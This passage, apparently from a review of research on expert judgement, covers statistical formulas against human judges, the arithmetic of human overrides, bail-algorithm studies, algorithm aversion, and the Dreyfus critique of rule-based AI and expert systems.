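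Experts were more consistent than novices, but no more accurate once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks. In the tasks that experts judged, however, C averaged 0.17, against 0.03 for novices. Dawes and colleagues had written in 1993 that the part of judgement outside the linear formula was consistently unrelated to accuracy, which looks too strong for experts. Experts did have useful knowledge that the formula missed, but seldom enough to match their models. Given their average figures for the other terms in the equation, they would have needed a C of about 0.23.

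The models' advantage also shrank when judges had to find the cues themselves instead of receiving them from an experimenter. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who found their own cues had an average validity of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for those who were given them. These figures come from different studies with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, add that earlier meta-analyses did not correct for measurement error and similar flaws in study design, which may have distorted conclusions about why results differ between studies.

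### Equal weights and random weights

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes wrote "I was wrong" about the intuitive explanation of bootstrapping he had given in 1971. He had written that a decision maker may follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and that a formula extracts the principles and drops the lapses.

Dawes changed his mind after trying a control that nobody had run. If a formula modelled on a judge works because it distils the judge's expertise, it should do better than one with random weights. Dawes had a research assistant build 10,000 random-weight formulas for each of several prediction problems, keeping only the direction of each cue (a higher paranoia score counts towards psychosis, never against it). On average, these formulas did about as well as the models of the judges. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan published the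 finding in 1974, and Dawes's 1979 paper brought together five comparisons.

| What people predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
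| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Dawes calls a formula improper if its weights are not chosen to best fit the outcomes. Models of judges, random weights and equal weights all give improper formulas. In every row, equal weights did better than both the judges and the models of the judges.

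Inconsistency may still explain why the judges did worse than the formulas. Kahneman and Klein hold that noise in human judgement is the only plausible explanation of why a model beats the person it copies, and the random formulas fit that view because they too are always consistent. But the random formulas undermine the belief that the judge's particular weights were worth preserving. For the Oregon faculty ratings, those weights were clearly worse than random ones. That row also has the table's weakest evidence on how well the human judges predicted, because Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later faculty ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

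Crude weights do so well mostly because of arithmetic. Suppose that two uncorrelated cues are put on a common scale, so that an average applicant scores zero on each, and that the best formula gives the second cue twice the weight of the first. The scores from a formula with equal weights correlate 0.95 with those from the best formula. Even if a formula doubles the wrong cue, the correlation is still 0.80. This correlation is the G of the lens equation, so if the best formula has a validity of 0.50, the equal-weights formula has a validity of about 0.47 and the backwards one 0.40. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for this wide region around the best weights where the choice hardly matters. The direction of each weight does matter, because a formula that keeps the best weights but subtracts the more important cue instead of adding it correlates −0.60 with the best formula, and its predictions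 are worse than chance.

Equal weights must also beat the average random formula, and Dawes gives a short proof. The sum of several predictors that all point the right way is more valid than the predictors are on average, because their errors partly cancel. For example, if two uncorrelated cues each have a validity of 0.30, their sum has a validity of 0.42. Random formulas are also predictors that point the right way, and their average is the equal-weights formula.

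Fitted weights are better in principle, but shrinkage reduces their advantage when cases are few. Dawes's rule of thumb is that a formula needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases. The Illinois study, with 90 students and ten cues, had only nine. With plentiful data from the 861 psychiatric profiles, fitted weights on all eleven scales did much better than equal weights (0.46 against 0.34). But Goldberg's rule, which gives equal weight to just five scales, reached 0.44. Picking the right five scales mattered far more than finding exact weights for them, which fits Dawes and Corrigan's remark that the trick is to know "what variables to look at and then know how to add".

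All of this depends on the cues having a steady direction, so that more of a cue makes the outcome likelier whatever the other cues show. Dawes argued in a 1972 bulletin that most real prediction problems meet this condition or can be made to meet it. Body temperature in sepsis does not, since a very low reading is as worrying as a high one, but a nurse can recode it as distance from normal. When cues do have a steady direction, a sum can approximate quite complicated relationships. In the clearest case, the experimenters assigned each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness together in pairs and adding the products. An equal-weights sum correlated 0.97 with these values, even though the rule that produced them has no simple weights. Errors in measuring the cues make the sum a closer approximation still, because they blur any sharp thresholds in the true relationship.

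Dawes's best-known example is a formula that predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argues from how often they make love. Of 42 couples in Missouri, 30 called themselves happy, and 28 of those made love more often than they argued. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. The difference correlated 0.40 with happiness ratings in a later Oregon study and 0.81 in a Texas study, but the Texas couples rated their happiness after counting, which may have shaped their answers. One participant decided to divorce when she saw her totals. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore advises anyone who tries the formula to ask about the relationship first.

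An equal-weight formula can also help when there is no measured outcome to fit it to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, civil liberties groups objected, and both sides hired ballistics experts to argue for their bullet. Hammond and a colleague, Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and the policymakers named three goals: stopping an attacker from firing back, causing little serious injury, and sparing bystanders. Hammond and Adelman asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on each goal. The policymakers could not agree on how important each goal was, so the researchers weighted them equally. The top-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Dawes admits that the weights mattered even less than usual here, because any weighting would have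 picked one of the same eight bullets, the only ones not plainly worse than another.

The most common complaint about these formulas was that they predict poorly. One dean told Dawes that a formula with a validity of 0.4 was not much better than a committee with 0.2, because "Twice nothing is nothing." If half the applicants are admitted and half would succeed, that difference raises the number of correct predictions from 60 in a hundred to 70. Dawes thought the dean was assuming that some better method could predict the rest of the outcome, when much of a career depends on luck that nobody can foresee at admission. When critics suggested that better judges would do better, he replied that they had had 25 years to produce some. His reply is fair for the prediction problems in these studies, where the cues were already in numbers and the outcome was clear, but it has less force where the judge's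 contribution is to notice which facts to consider.

### Good observers, poor combiners

Dawes explains the whole pattern by saying that people are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". His main evidence is Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, in which a formula using the pathologists' nine ratings predicted survival but their overall verdicts did not. In some of the correlations, patients with worse verdicts tended to live longer. All 193 patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient survived. He also tested the formula on patients whose data he had not used to build it.

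In the lens equation, inconsistency only shrinks a judge's validity towards zero, so it cannot explain a verdict with no validity at all unless the verdict was almost pure noise. More probably the pathologists were weighing the features wrongly, so that G was close to zero, and in that case a model of their verdicts would have been as useless as the verdicts. Using the information in the slides required weights derived from the patients' survival. One reservation is that the pathologists rated the severity of the disease and did not forecast how long each patient would live, though it is hard to see what use a clinician could make of a severity rating that has no connection with survival in a fatal disease.

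Einhorn's result suggests having experts record what they see and a formula combine their observations. It also explains why experts find the research so hard to believe. They often do see things a novice misses, and they take this as evidence that their conclusions are better too.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl listed tasks that people still did better than machines, such as reading faces and translating. They did not think this was a case for clinical judgement, since an observer's report can go into a formula like any other fact. The list is now out of date. Software routinely translates ordinary text between the major languages, and general-purpose AI models describe the people and expressions in a photograph, though it is disputed how far an expression reveals what somebody feels, even to a human reader. Dawes's 1979 example of expert coding was the chess grandmaster,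 who sees which moves are worth considering, but chess programs have long been better than grandmasters.

These changes weaken the case for the human observer, which Dawes and his colleagues had left intact. Einhorn needed pathologists to turn a slide into nine numbers before any formula could use it. A neural network, a program that learns its own features from examples, can learn directly from slide images which parts go with short survival, if there are records of enough patients with known outcomes. The network then selects and codes the information as well as adding it up. People keep their advantage with facts that no camera or record has captured, such as the dialysis catheter that Hart found by examining his patient. Somebody also still has to decide, as the Denver policymakers did, which outcomes are worth predicting.

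## From 1954 on: when people may overrule a formula

A nurse who notices a fact that no record contains still has to decide whether it is reason enough to reject the formula's answer. Meehl raised this problem in his 1954 book with an example that writers have used ever since. In it, a formula predicts from a man's age and habits that there is a 90 percent chance he will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has broken his leg. Anyone would lower the estimate, and Meehl agreed that they should.

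The formula ignores broken legs because too few people in the data had one for its makers to estimate a weight for it. A broken-leg case is therefore one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In the lens equation, someone who can spot such facts has a positive C.

The example is convincing because there is little doubt about either the fact or its consequence. Anyone can see a plaster cast, and a man in one will probably stay at home however much he likes films. Hart's catheter was nearly as clear a case, since it was in plain view and its meaning was well known.

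Most of the exceptions that professionals claim are less clear. Beebe's patient had leukaemia, which can disturb the readings that set off a sepsis alert but also makes infection more likely, so it is a reason both to doubt the alert and to take it seriously. In psychology the supposed exception is often an inference, for example that a patient is hiding hostility, and the psychologist reaches it by the same clinical judgement whose accuracy is in question. Every patient is also unusual in some way, so a clinician who looks for a reason to set the formula aside will nearly always find one.

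Dawes and colleagues describe how he tested this at the University of Oregon. He had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55 percent of the applicants whom the psychology admissions committee considered and rejected, and none of those it accepted. The next year he told the other committee members that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he also passed on anyone below it who seemed to have a particular strength. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For each one there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The test didn't measure how the rejected applicants would have done as students, but it suggests that a strength can look exceptional until one compares it with other applicants' strengths.

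### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right on 800 of 1,000 cases. If an overseer changes 100 of its answers at random, about 80 of the changes spoil a right answer and about 20 correct a wrong one, which leaves about 740 right. With only two possible answers, every override either adds a right answer or removes one. If a share h of n overrides falls on the formula's errors, the number of right answers changes by n(2h − 1), so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides fall on errors.

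Overrides of any formula must be right more than half the time to improve accuracy, which is much harder when the formula is rarely wrong. A formula that is right on 980 of 1,000 cases makes only 20 errors. An overseer who changes 100 of its answers can at best correct all 20 errors and change 80 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 920 correct, 60 fewer than the formula alone.

The table shows results for a fairly skilled overseer, who overrides 60 percent of the formula's errors and 10 percent of its right answers. The last column gives the ratio of the first rate to the second that an overseer must exceed to improve on the formula.

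| Right answers in 1,000, formula alone | After 100 random overrides | After this overseer's overrides | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 740 | 840 | 4 |
| 900 | 820 | 870 | 9 |
| 980 | 884 | 894 | 49 |

This overseer is six times as likely to override an error as a right answer, which is enough to improve the first formula but not the other two. A person who improves on a mediocre formula can therefore make a good one less accurate, with no change in skill. An organisation that adopts a better formula may also need to change its rules on overriding.

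A formula's overall accuracy is also only a rough guide to its accuracy in a single case. Many formulas give a probability, and one that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be little better than chance for some patients and almost always right for others. A modest extra fact can justify overruling a formula that puts the chance of infection at 55 percent, but at 98 percent the fact has to be about as decisive as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

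The overseer's job is harder when there are more than two possible answers, because someone who correctly suspects that a diagnosis is wrong may replace it with another wrong one.

The calculation changes further when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that missing an infection does ten times as much harm as a needless test. Overriding "no infection" is then worthwhile if the chance of infection is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Overriding "infection" is worthwhile only if the chance that the patient is well is above ten in eleven, or about 91 percent. If a doctor overrides 100 negative results and finds 20 infections, the answers become less accurate, with 80 new errors against 20 corrections, but the doctor has prevented harm equal to 200 needless tests while causing 80.

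This argument favours cautious overrides only if the formula does not already allow for the harm of a miss. Designers often set an alarm to go off at a low probability because a miss would do serious harm. An overseer who then adds a margin of caution counts that harm twice.

### People who saw the rule's answer

Researchers can test whether people improve on a formula by overruling it if they give them the formula's answer and let them depart from it. Leonard Rorer and Goldberg did so in the 1960s with Goldberg's rule for psychiatric test profiles. Dawes and colleagues report that the experts who had the rule still made less valid judgements than the rule alone.

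In 1986 Dawes, Hal Arkes and Caryn Christensen ran a similar experiment about baseball. Participants had to say which of two players had won the National League's Most Valuable Player award in various years between 1940 and 1961. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Applying this rule to every question would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, even though they may have remembered some of the winners, apparently because they used the rule less often. However, the experimenters measured expertise with a test of baseball's rules and terms, and knowing these does not necessarily help anyone predict how sportswriters vote.

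The results of one clinical experiment were more mixed. Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, asked five experienced psychologists and five interns to decide from the intelligence-test records of 24 people, half of whom had brain damage, which ones had it. The raters judged the records first unaided, then with a rule's scores and verdict printed at the bottom. The rule compared each person's IQ with the level expected from their education and from their occupation.

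| | Alone | With the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interns | 63% | 67% |
| Experienced psychologists | 58% | 75% |
| The rule | 83% | – |

Both groups did better with the rule than without it, though neither did as well as the rule alone. But the percentages are based on strict scoring, which gave a group credit for a record only if at least four of its five members were right. Individually, two of the experienced psychologists matched the rule's 20 correct answers when they could see it, and a third got 21. One intern matched the rule before seeing it, then scored below it afterwards.

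The experienced psychologists improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On their own they wrongly classed six of the twelve healthy people as impaired, and with the rule only one, although they missed one more of the people with brain damage. The rule alone got 20 of the 24 records right and the psychologists using it got 18, so as a group they showed no sign of improving on the rule, but with so few records the gap could easily be chance. Leli and Filskov advised clinicians to rely heavily on a valid formula, advice that the interns' results support better than the psychologists' do.

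Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians allowed to "improve" on a formula had done worse than the formula alone in the few settings anyone had studied, and they regretted that there were so few. In the early experiments, overseers had only the printed test record and no patient to look at, so they were unlikely to discover a fact the formula had missed, such as a broken leg.

### Managers, forecasters and outside information

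Business forecasters usually know things that their models omit. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared simple statistical models with managers in five business forecasting situations. In all five, combining the two forecasts beat using either one alone. On average, the combination raised R², the square of the validity, by 0.09 (16 percent) over the better single forecast, which implies that validity rose from roughly 0.75 to 0.81.

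They recommended, as a rule of thumb, giving equal weight to the model and the manager. Each makes a forecast, and a fixed rule averages the two, so the manager does not choose when to depart from the model, as happens with overriding. If their errors are unrelated, some of them cancel, and the average has smaller squared errors than the model alone as long as the manager's squared errors are less than three times the model's. A manager who forecasts worse than the model can therefore still improve the result. The advantage shrinks if manager and model tend to go wrong on the same cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the manager's squared errors must be less than about 1.7 times the model's for the average to do better.

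Dawes and colleagues raised the same objection as they did to the intensive-care study, that the people had more information than the models. They pointed to Blattberg and Hoch's own remark that the experts had "inside information", which Blattberg and Hoch had chosen to call intuition. Dawes and colleagues advised putting such information into the model, and urged people to "use their heads to improve their models". That works for facts that recur, such as a yearly promotion, but less well for a strike at a competitor, which has no past record from which to estimate a weight. Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an average of the model's and the manager's forecasts is itself a formula, with the manager's impression as one of its two inputs.

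Economic forecasters, like overseers, make their changes case by case, and they too seem to gain from it. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models with three models that nobody adjusted. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate. In a comparison of adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same models, the adjustments helped more often than not. Both comparisons had significant exceptions.

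Whether an adjustment improves a forecast seems to depend on its size. In 2009 Robert Fildes and colleagues examined forecasts of product demand at four supply-chain companies, where planners could alter the software's figure. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate and larger ones tended to improve them, according to the summary in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). This is probably because planners make large adjustments when they know something specific, such as that a big customer has just cancelled, whereas small ones are often tinkering. If so, the large adjustments are the broken-leg cases, and a company could improve its forecasts by forbidding the small ones.

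Baek and colleagues ran their own classroom test, in which 69 participants decided how much stock to order for a shop over several periods. When participants saw a standard inventory formula's recommendation before making the final decision, their normalised profit was 0.466, compared with 0.376 for the formula alone. They also had product descriptions and calendar dates, so they could expect, for example, that swimwear would sell better in summer. The formula could not use this information and assumed that demand was stable. People improved on the formula a lot because it obviously left out useful information, so this result fits the first row of the table of overrides better than the last.

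### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Bail courts provide a much larger test, with professionals doing their usual work. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from 2016 to 2020. The judges receive a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant and are free to ignore both. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and recommends detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 18 percent of all recommendations, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

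An override may reflect a different view of the defendant or just a different view of how many people a court should jail. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 85 of every 100 defendants, they measured the share of those 85 who missed a court date or were arrested for a new offence. They compared it with the share expected had the algorithm released the 85 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does, but is more lenient, will do exactly as well as the algorithm on this test.

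The selective-labels problem arises here too, and like Kleinberg and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For all defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share that the judge released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Many judges already released almost all defendants with low scores, so little extrapolation was needed. Repeating this for a range of cut-offs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

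An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, and automatic decisions at the same release rates would have prevented around 300 offences a year. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain than the 90 percent figure, with a standard error of 14 points, but even the lower end of its range is a poor result for experienced judges.

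The judges were poor at choosing whom to jail. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone, so the defendants in jail were on average less risky than those released. Releasing everyone would still have meant that more defendants committed misconduct, about 147 in every 1,000 instead of 132, because 170 more would have been free.

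The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. This is unlikely to be luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise. The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same risk of misconduct.

Angelova and colleagues then looked for what set the better judges apart. The data were too noisy to identify the best 10 percent individually, so they compared judges who were relatively likely to be among them with all the rest. Years of experience, gender, race, party and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts that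 the algorithm used, but they differed in how they used other facts.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to impose bail, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to jail unrelated low-risk defendants because the earlier case was fresh in their memory. This had no detectable effect on misconduct.

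The additional facts were mostly in a written report. Judges in this city usually decided from that report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes by video link. The better judges therefore made better use of entries in the report that the algorithm left out, rather than reading faces or voices. The algorithm's designers could in principle add some of those entries to the score. Dawes and colleagues proposed this remedy in 1993, but someone would first have to find out which entries the better judges rely on.

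The result depends on the straight line that Angelova and colleagues used to estimate the missing outcomes. They tried several alternatives, including one that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst or best about the rest, and still found that at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The result also depends on the judges' aims. In this city the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases a parent for the sake of the children counts as making a mistake. The same comparison would be unfair at sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims. The version published in 2025 repeats the 90 percent estimate.

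Findings from other professions are similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study of hiring, in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. They also cite a 2021 study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. But they cite other evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not apply.

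### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People who override too often may trust formulas too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In five experiments, participants first watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's later forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it do better than the person. This seems to be because people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

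An overseer will almost certainly see such mistakes. A formula that is right 80 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of making at least one error in its first ten cases. If one error is enough to shake the overseer's trust, they will start overriding the formula early and, by the arithmetic above, do more harm than good.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person. This held for estimates about a picture, forecasts of how popular songs would become, and predictions of romantic attraction. Researchers who were asked to predict the result expected the reverse.

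The two findings are compatible because the participants were in different positions. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they were mostly comparing one adviser with another. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, much as an overseer does. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than ordinary people did, and this made them less accurate, much as it did the baseball experts in 1986. Too much trust can also do harm, which engineers who study automation bias have examined.

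People also follow or depart from recommendations for reasons other than trust. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright interprets this to mean that judges who follow the recommendation have less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges probably learned nothing new about the algorithm in the weeks before the election, but a crime by a released defendant would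 have hurt them more then.

People may be more willing to use a formula if they can adjust its results. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even when the experimenters allowed only very small changes. These participants' forecasts were also more accurate, because those who rejected the algorithm had to rely on their own. This complicates the case for forbidding small adjustments at companies like those that Fildes and colleagues studied. The adjustments may lower accuracy a little, but planners who cannot make any may stop using the software's forecasts altogether.

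## 1965 to 1992: the Dreyfus case for human intuition

Meehl and his successors compared experts' answers with those of formulas, which did not require a theory of how experts think. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus started with how experts think, arguing that skilled people do not work by rules and that a rule-based program therefore cannot have their skill.

Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, who worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its new work in artificial intelligence, which Herbert Simon led with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Dreyfus concluded that Simon and Newell were on the wrong track, and they criticised his report vigorously.

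Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, held the field to its own forecasts. Simon had said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. With two years left, the chess program that Newell and Simon had helped to write had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner. (Computers have since done both things, decades later than Simon predicted.)

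Dreyfus blamed what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking can be broken down into discrete, determinate operations. Anyone who held it had to suppose that a programmer could write down every relevant fact, and every rule for using the facts, in a context-free form that meant the same thing in any situation. A speed of ten miles an hour is context-free, but "dangerous" is not, because whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and how far the game has gone.

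Dreyfus illustrated the difficulty with betting on horses. He allowed that a program with data on each horse's age, jockey and past results might do fairly well, perhaps better than the average handicapper. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or a jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, and if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. He thought people avoid this problem because they hold these possibilities on the fringes of consciousness until one matters.

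This is the same problem as Meehl's broken leg. Meehl accepted that such cases exist and asked how often people are right when they claim to have found one. Dreyfus did not ask that question, and noticing the jockey's quarrel helps a gambler little if most of the other things the gambler notices don't affect the race.

Dreyfus expected computers to do well at rote tasks and at games simple enough to calculate fully, but to make little progress in chess and none in everyday language. He was wrong about chess and language. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, identified the weak point in Dreyfus's reasoning early. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) complained that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. Still, the stagnation Dreyfus described was real. In a review of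 the field published in 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill found that most of its researchers were disappointed with 25 years of results.

### The five stages

The brothers developed their account of skill in reports for the US Air Force on how pilots learn. In *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1979) distinguished features from aspects. A beginner can read a feature, such as an altitude of 200 feet, off an instrument, but a pilot learns from examples to see an aspect, such as being too high on the approach to a runway.

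Their evidence included an Air Force study of pilots looking for abnormal instrument readings. Instructors found these readings faster and more accurately than students did, but only the students seemed to scan the panel in a systematic pattern. The instructors may not have been following a rule, or they may have been following one too complicated for the researchers to detect.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, named the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) has the version most people know, which adds the advanced beginner after the novice and makes the expert the final stage.

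Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus built their model of skill acquisition mainly from performers' descriptions of learning, including an account of learning to improvise jazz, and from flying manuals and interviews with pilots. They distrusted laboratory experiments because people may behave differently in them. In one study, judges who set bail and sentences in a laboratory followed published guidelines, but in court the same judges relied heavily on what attorneys and probation officers recommended. The distrust was reasonable, but performers' descriptions are also limited, because people cannot report mental steps they are unaware of.

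The brothers did cite one experiment, in which 24 people had to decide which of four envelopes to turn over to check a rule about stamps on sealed letters. Twenty-two got it right, compared with seven when the same people faced the same logical problem in arbitrary symbols. This supports the brothers' view that people think better about familiar, concrete cases than about abstract ones, but it has no bearing on whether learners pass through five stages.

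| Stage | What the learner notices | Where the plan comes from | How the learner chooses an action | Level in chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Context-free features | No plan | By rule | Beginner |
| Advanced beginner | Features, and aspects learned from examples | No plan | By rules and maxims | Improving beginner |
| Competent | The same | Deliberate choice | By reasoning | Class A, a strong club player |
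| Proficient | The same | It comes to mind | By reasoning | Master |
| Expert | The same | It comes to mind | It comes to mind | International master or grandmaster |

Stuart Dreyfus (2004) summarises the book's account in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* and illustrates it with a driver's progress. The novice learns to shift into second gear when the speedometer needle reaches ten. Anyone can apply this rule, but the car will stall if the driver shifts too soon on a hill or with a heavy load.

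After some practice on real roads, the advanced beginner also listens to the engine, shifting up when it sounds as if it is racing and down when it sounds as if it is straining. Nobody can define the sound of a straining engine by a list of features, so the learner needs to hear a few examples. The brothers call an instruction to shift by engine sound a maxim, because it is useful only to someone who already has some driving experience.

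The driver now notices more things than anyone can attend to, and becomes competent by choosing a plan that treats some of them as important and ignoring the rest. On a curve leading off the motorway, the competent driver concentrates on speed and ignores the gears. After considering the speed, the road surface and the time available, the driver may conclude that the car is going too fast, and must then decide whether to ease off the accelerator or brake, and when.

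No manual can list the right plan for every situation, so competent drivers are responsible for their choices in a way that beginners are not. They are relieved when a curve goes well and shaken when the car starts to skid. Stuart Dreyfus thinks these feelings are necessary for further progress, since they strengthen the plans that worked and weaken those that failed. He cites the nursing researcher Patricia Benner, who found that student nurses who kept an emotional distance from their work stopped improving and eventually burned out.

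The proficient driver no longer has to choose the plan. When approaching a curve in the rain, this driver feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it. People learn to judge a situation intuitively before they learn to respond to it intuitively, because there are far fewer ways to see a situation than to respond to it, and they need more experience to find out which responses work.

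Experts respond as soon as they perceive a situation, without comparing alternatives. An expert driver approaching a curve, for example, lifts off the accelerator and brakes as much as the curve requires. The Dreyfus brothers think this is possible because the expert has stored a huge number of situations, each with an action that worked. By one estimate, strong chess players have stored 50,000 to 100,000 types of position.

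Simon would have agreed with much of this, since he held that intuition is recognition, but he and the Dreyfus brothers disagreed about what the expert recognises. In his theory, a chess master breaks a position into familiar groups of pieces, which a program can also store. The brothers thought that the expert sees the whole position as similar to an earlier one without first breaking it into parts.

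### Why rules collected from experts would not be enough

Expert systems were programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules collected from human experts. Their leading advocate, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, thought that experts reason by rules of thumb they have stopped noticing, just as adults tie their shoes without thinking about the steps. On this view, a programmer has to elicit the rules from the expert and write them into the program.

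Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, argue that the rules are no longer there to collect:

1. Beginners follow rules that a teacher gives them.
2. As they gain experience, memories of particular situations, and of what worked in them, replace the rules.
3. When a programmer asks experts for their rules, they can only recall the ones they learned as beginners.
4. A program can apply those rules faster and more reliably than any beginner, but it has none of the experience that replaced them, so it is "at best competent".

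Feigenbaum's interviews with experts gave the Dreyfus brothers some support. When he suggested a rule, the expert would often agree, then add that it stopped being true once you had seen enough patients or rocks. Feigenbaum complained that at this point knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases". The brothers answered that this is exactly what expert knowledge is. They compared him to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for a rule that picks out pious acts and got only examples.

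Most of the argument depends on step 2, particularly the claim that the rules have gone rather than become unconscious. In 1979 the brothers pointed out that skilled performers get worse when they attend to individual movements, and that a touch typist may be unable to say which finger types the letter b. Neither observation settles the matter, because if the typist were following unconscious rules, attention might also disrupt the typing, and the typist would be just as unable to state the rules.

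Even if every step is right, Dreyfus's argument covers only programs whose makers got the rules by asking experts. Goldberg never asked his psychologists for their rules, yet most of the formulas he fitted to their decisions were more accurate than the psychologists themselves. Formulas fitted to outcomes depend even less on what experts can say about how they decide. So Dreyfus could be right about expert systems and Meehl right about formulas, and computers might match experts by methods that no expert uses, as chess programs later did.

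The brothers knew that some programs had done as well as experts, including MYCIN in medicine and others that diagnosed patients from personality tests. In a 1979 footnote, they answered that this happened only when experts were "artificially restricted to the same objective data". Meehl's successors thought a fair test required this restriction. The brothers cared about the expert's whole performance, including what the expert sees in the room. But the restriction cannot explain most of the results in psychology, because the clinicians usually had more information than the formula and still rarely did better.

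A better reply for the Dreyfus brothers is that their expert has acted many times and found out what worked, as a driver does at every curve, while many clinicians never learn how their predictions turned out. Those clinicians may have long experience without being experts in the Dreyfus sense. But the judges Goldberg trained with feedback on every profile still did not match his rule.

### How experts check an intuition

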